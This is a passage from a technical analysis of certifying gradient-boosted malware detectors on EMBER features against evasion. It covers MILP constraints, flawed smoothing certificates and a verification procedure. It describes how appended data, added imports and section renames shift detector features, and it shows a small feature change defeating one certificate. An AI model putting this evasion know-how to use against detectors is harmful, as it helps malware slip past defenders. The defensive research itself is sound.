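Restricting the attacker shrinks the problem further. If the attacker can only append data to a file, the edit affects the two byte histograms (256 features each), 104 string features and the file size. These are 617 of the 2,351 features in the original EMBER vector. Every test on the other 1,734 features has a fixed outcome, so the solver can drop any leaf that requires a different outcome.

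Merging may also be practical at this size. Merging the 500 trees in pairs gives at most 250 × 64², or about a million, combinations of leaves. Merging them in groups of four could give about two billion, although a small box would rule out most of those.

### Features that move together

The next table shows which dependencies a box omits and which a MILP can encode. It covers the main groups in the original feature set, plus two that Joyce and colleagues added for EMBER2024.

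| Feature group | What a box ignores | Can a MILP state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | Shares sum to one and depend on file size | Yes |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Shares sum to one, and each window's bytes determine its entropy | Only the sum |
| Strings | Average length is total characters divided by number of strings | Yes, but not the entropy of the strings |
| Imports | Function slots, library slots and the import count change together | Yes |
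| Sections | Renaming a section moves its size, entropy and virtual size together | Yes |
| Signatures (EMBER2024) | One feature is the gap between the certificate date and the compilation date | Yes |
| Parsing warnings (EMBER2024) | 88 features depend on how the parser reads a damaged file | Only where the parser follows simple rules |

Appended data is a good test of what a MILP can express. Suppose a file has N bytes, of which c_j have the value j. The attacker appends n bytes, of which a_j have that value. The new share, (c_j + a_j)/(N + n), isn't linear in the attacker's choices. But a tree only compares it with a threshold τ, and the test

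(c_j + a_j)/(N + n) ≤ τ

is equivalent to

c_j + a_j ≤ τ · (N + n)

which is linear. With the further constraint that the a_j add up to n, the solver can describe the byte histogram and the file size exactly.

The example file from Anderson and Roth has 33,334 bytes, of which 3,818 are zeros. To raise the share of zeros above 0.20, an attacker must append at least 3,562 more, which makes the file at least 36,896 bytes long. A box would let the share rise while the file size stayed the same.

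Other ratios, such as average string length and section size divided by file size, work the same way. Entropy doesn't, because it involves logarithms. The defender can instead give the solver a range that contains every entropy the attacker could produce, which keeps the certificate sound but makes it harder to obtain.

These constraints can slow the solver down. Linking a count to the outcome of a test usually takes a "big-M" constraint, which includes a large constant so that it has no effect when it doesn't apply. Such constants tend to loosen the relaxation, and Kantchelian and colleagues designed their encoding to avoid them.

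Imports are easier. Anderson and Roth use scikit-learn's hashing function, which by default adds 1 to a function's slot or subtracts 1, depending on the function's name. An added import can therefore lower a feature, and two imports in the same slot can cancel out. If u_j and d_j are the numbers of added imports that raise and lower slot j, the slot changes by u_j − d_j and the import count rises by the sum of all the u_j and d_j. An attacker who can add five functions can make at most five unit changes in total, whereas a box would have to let each of the 1,024 slots move by up to five in either direction.

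Renaming a section can change six features, because the new name can move the section's size, entropy and virtual size to different hash slots. In the example file, the code section contributes 3,584 bytes to its size slot, so renaming it can change two size features by that amount without changing any code.

### What has been verified so far

Searches of arXiv found no exact or approximate verification of a tree ensemble on EMBER features. The main papers on robust splits, TREANT, and large-spread ensembles do not use EMBER either.

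The closest work concerns small neural networks. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) used BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs with 2,381 features in the EMBER format. They checked 100 files per network, using networks with either no hidden layer or one with 4 or 16 neurons. They sorted the features into seven types and perturbed each type separately, because a radius that is large for one feature can be negligible for another. Some features reach about four billion before scaling, while binary features have a maximum of 1.

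Certifying a large number of trees isn't necessarily slow. *CERBO* (2026) certifies recourse, the changes a person could make to reverse a model's decision. It takes a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person for LightGBM and XGBoost models with up to 1,000 trees. But recourse is a different problem from evasion, and early stopping may have left some of these models with far fewer than 1,000 trees.

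### A smoothed LightGBM detector

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) claims certificates for a LightGBM model with 100 trees and 2,381 EMBER features. The method classifies 50 randomly altered copies of each feature vector and takes a majority vote. To make a copy, it divides the features into groups of about 50, sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. From the votes, it computes a lower bound p, at 99.9% confidence, on the probability that a random copy gets the winning label. It then puts p into the Gaussian-smoothing formula for the L2 radius, with σ = 0.3.

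That formula requires noise on every feature. Here, most features in most copies have no noise, so the guarantee doesn't follow. For example, suppose a one-feature detector labels a file malicious if the feature is at most 0.50, and a malicious file has a value of 0.49. The detector labels about 96% of the copies malicious, because the feature usually stays at 0.49 or becomes zero. With 48 of 50 votes, the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But if the attacker raises the feature by only 0.02, the share of copies labeled malicious drops to about 24% and the file evades detection.

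A valid certificate could instead count how many copies include a group the attacker changed. If the method keeps 80% of the groups, changing one group can affect 80% of the votes, enough to overturn any majority. If it kept 20%, a file with a true vote share above 70% could withstand any change to one group. Appending data would still be a problem because it changes the two byte histograms, which alone span more than ten groups.

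Even if the formula were valid, the radius would be very small, at most about 0.3 when all 50 votes agree. Giri and colleagues don't describe rescaling the features, and on the raw EMBER scale, adding a single import changes the import count by 1.

The experiments are more informative about accidental damage than about evasion. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious test files with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's code but keeps its behaviour. The ordinary model detected 99.80% of them and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the rewriting had almost no effect on either. A large difference appeared only after the researchers also corrupted the feature vectors. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary model detected 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed model had trained on similar noise, and random corruption is a much weaker test than a search for the worst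 change.

### Changing the features or the training data

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tests boosted trees against attacks that alter real programs. Its training set has 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files, and the test malware comes from 550 other families. The last column gives the share of the 200 attacked files for which all eight attacks failed.

| Boosted trees | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
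|---|---|---|
| All EMBER features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| All EMBER features, adversarial training | 97.6% | About 95% |
| EMBER features that known attacks don't lower | 93.8% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| All EMBER features, monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features, monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

Adversarial training looks like the best tradeoff in this table. Adding altered malware to the training data cut the share of files that evaded the model from 25% to about 5%, with no loss of AUC. However, the defender had 1,033 adversarial examples, apparently from the same software package as the test attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a new kind of attack. It also provides no certificate.

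The defender also has to control what enters the training set. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) adds adversarial samples to LightGBM's training set to study poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. It measures evasion on separate adversarial samples, which is also the right way to test a retrained detector.

The 40 hand-picked features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a signature. An attacker without the source code can raise these features but has difficulty lowering them. A monotone model that flags a malicious file is therefore guaranteed to keep flagging it, however much the attacker raises these features. But the model separates malware from benign files poorly, and it fails against attackers who can lower the features, such as malware authors with their own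 source code.

Making the model monotone didn't help with the full EMBER vector. Adding text to a file lowers the share of every character the text doesn't contain, so the attacker can still lower some features. Dropping every feature the known attacks could lower worked much better, and none of the 200 files then evaded the ordinary boosted trees. With a sample that small, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

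### A workable procedure

A defender could start with a smaller detector and a narrow set of edits, then widen the set as verification allows:

1. Train models with fewer trees and leaves, and keep the smallest one that detects enough malware at an acceptable false-positive rate. Joyce and colleagues didn't tune their models, so there may be room to shrink them. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* also found that shallow trees tended to be more robust at similar accuracy.
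2. Remove features instead of combining them. Abedin and Mehrub found only a modest loss of accuracy when they compressed the 2018 features into 150 principal components. But each component mixes many original features, so a box around the original features is no longer a box for the trees.
3. List the edits to cover, such as appending data or adding imports, and let only the features they affect change. Set each limit from the size of the edit, and include every side effect.
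4. Draw a random sample of malicious test files and score them at the deployed threshold. EMBER2024 has 303,000 malicious test files, which could take 210 days on one processor core at a minute each. A sample of 1,000 would take at most 17 hours and give a margin of error of about three percentage points.
5. Try to certify each detected file with a fast bound over the box. If that fails, use a MILP with the dependencies between features.
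6. Report the shares of files that are missed, certified, evaded and unknown, and count timeouts as unknown. Keep evasions that exist only as feature vectors separate from those confirmed with a working program, because turning a vector back into a program is difficult and sometimes impossible.
7. Repeat the verification after every retraining and every change of threshold. A new feature extractor also requires a new run. Elastic warns that a model trained on features from one version of its parsing library can give unpredictable results with another, and a certificate for the old vector says nothing about the new one.
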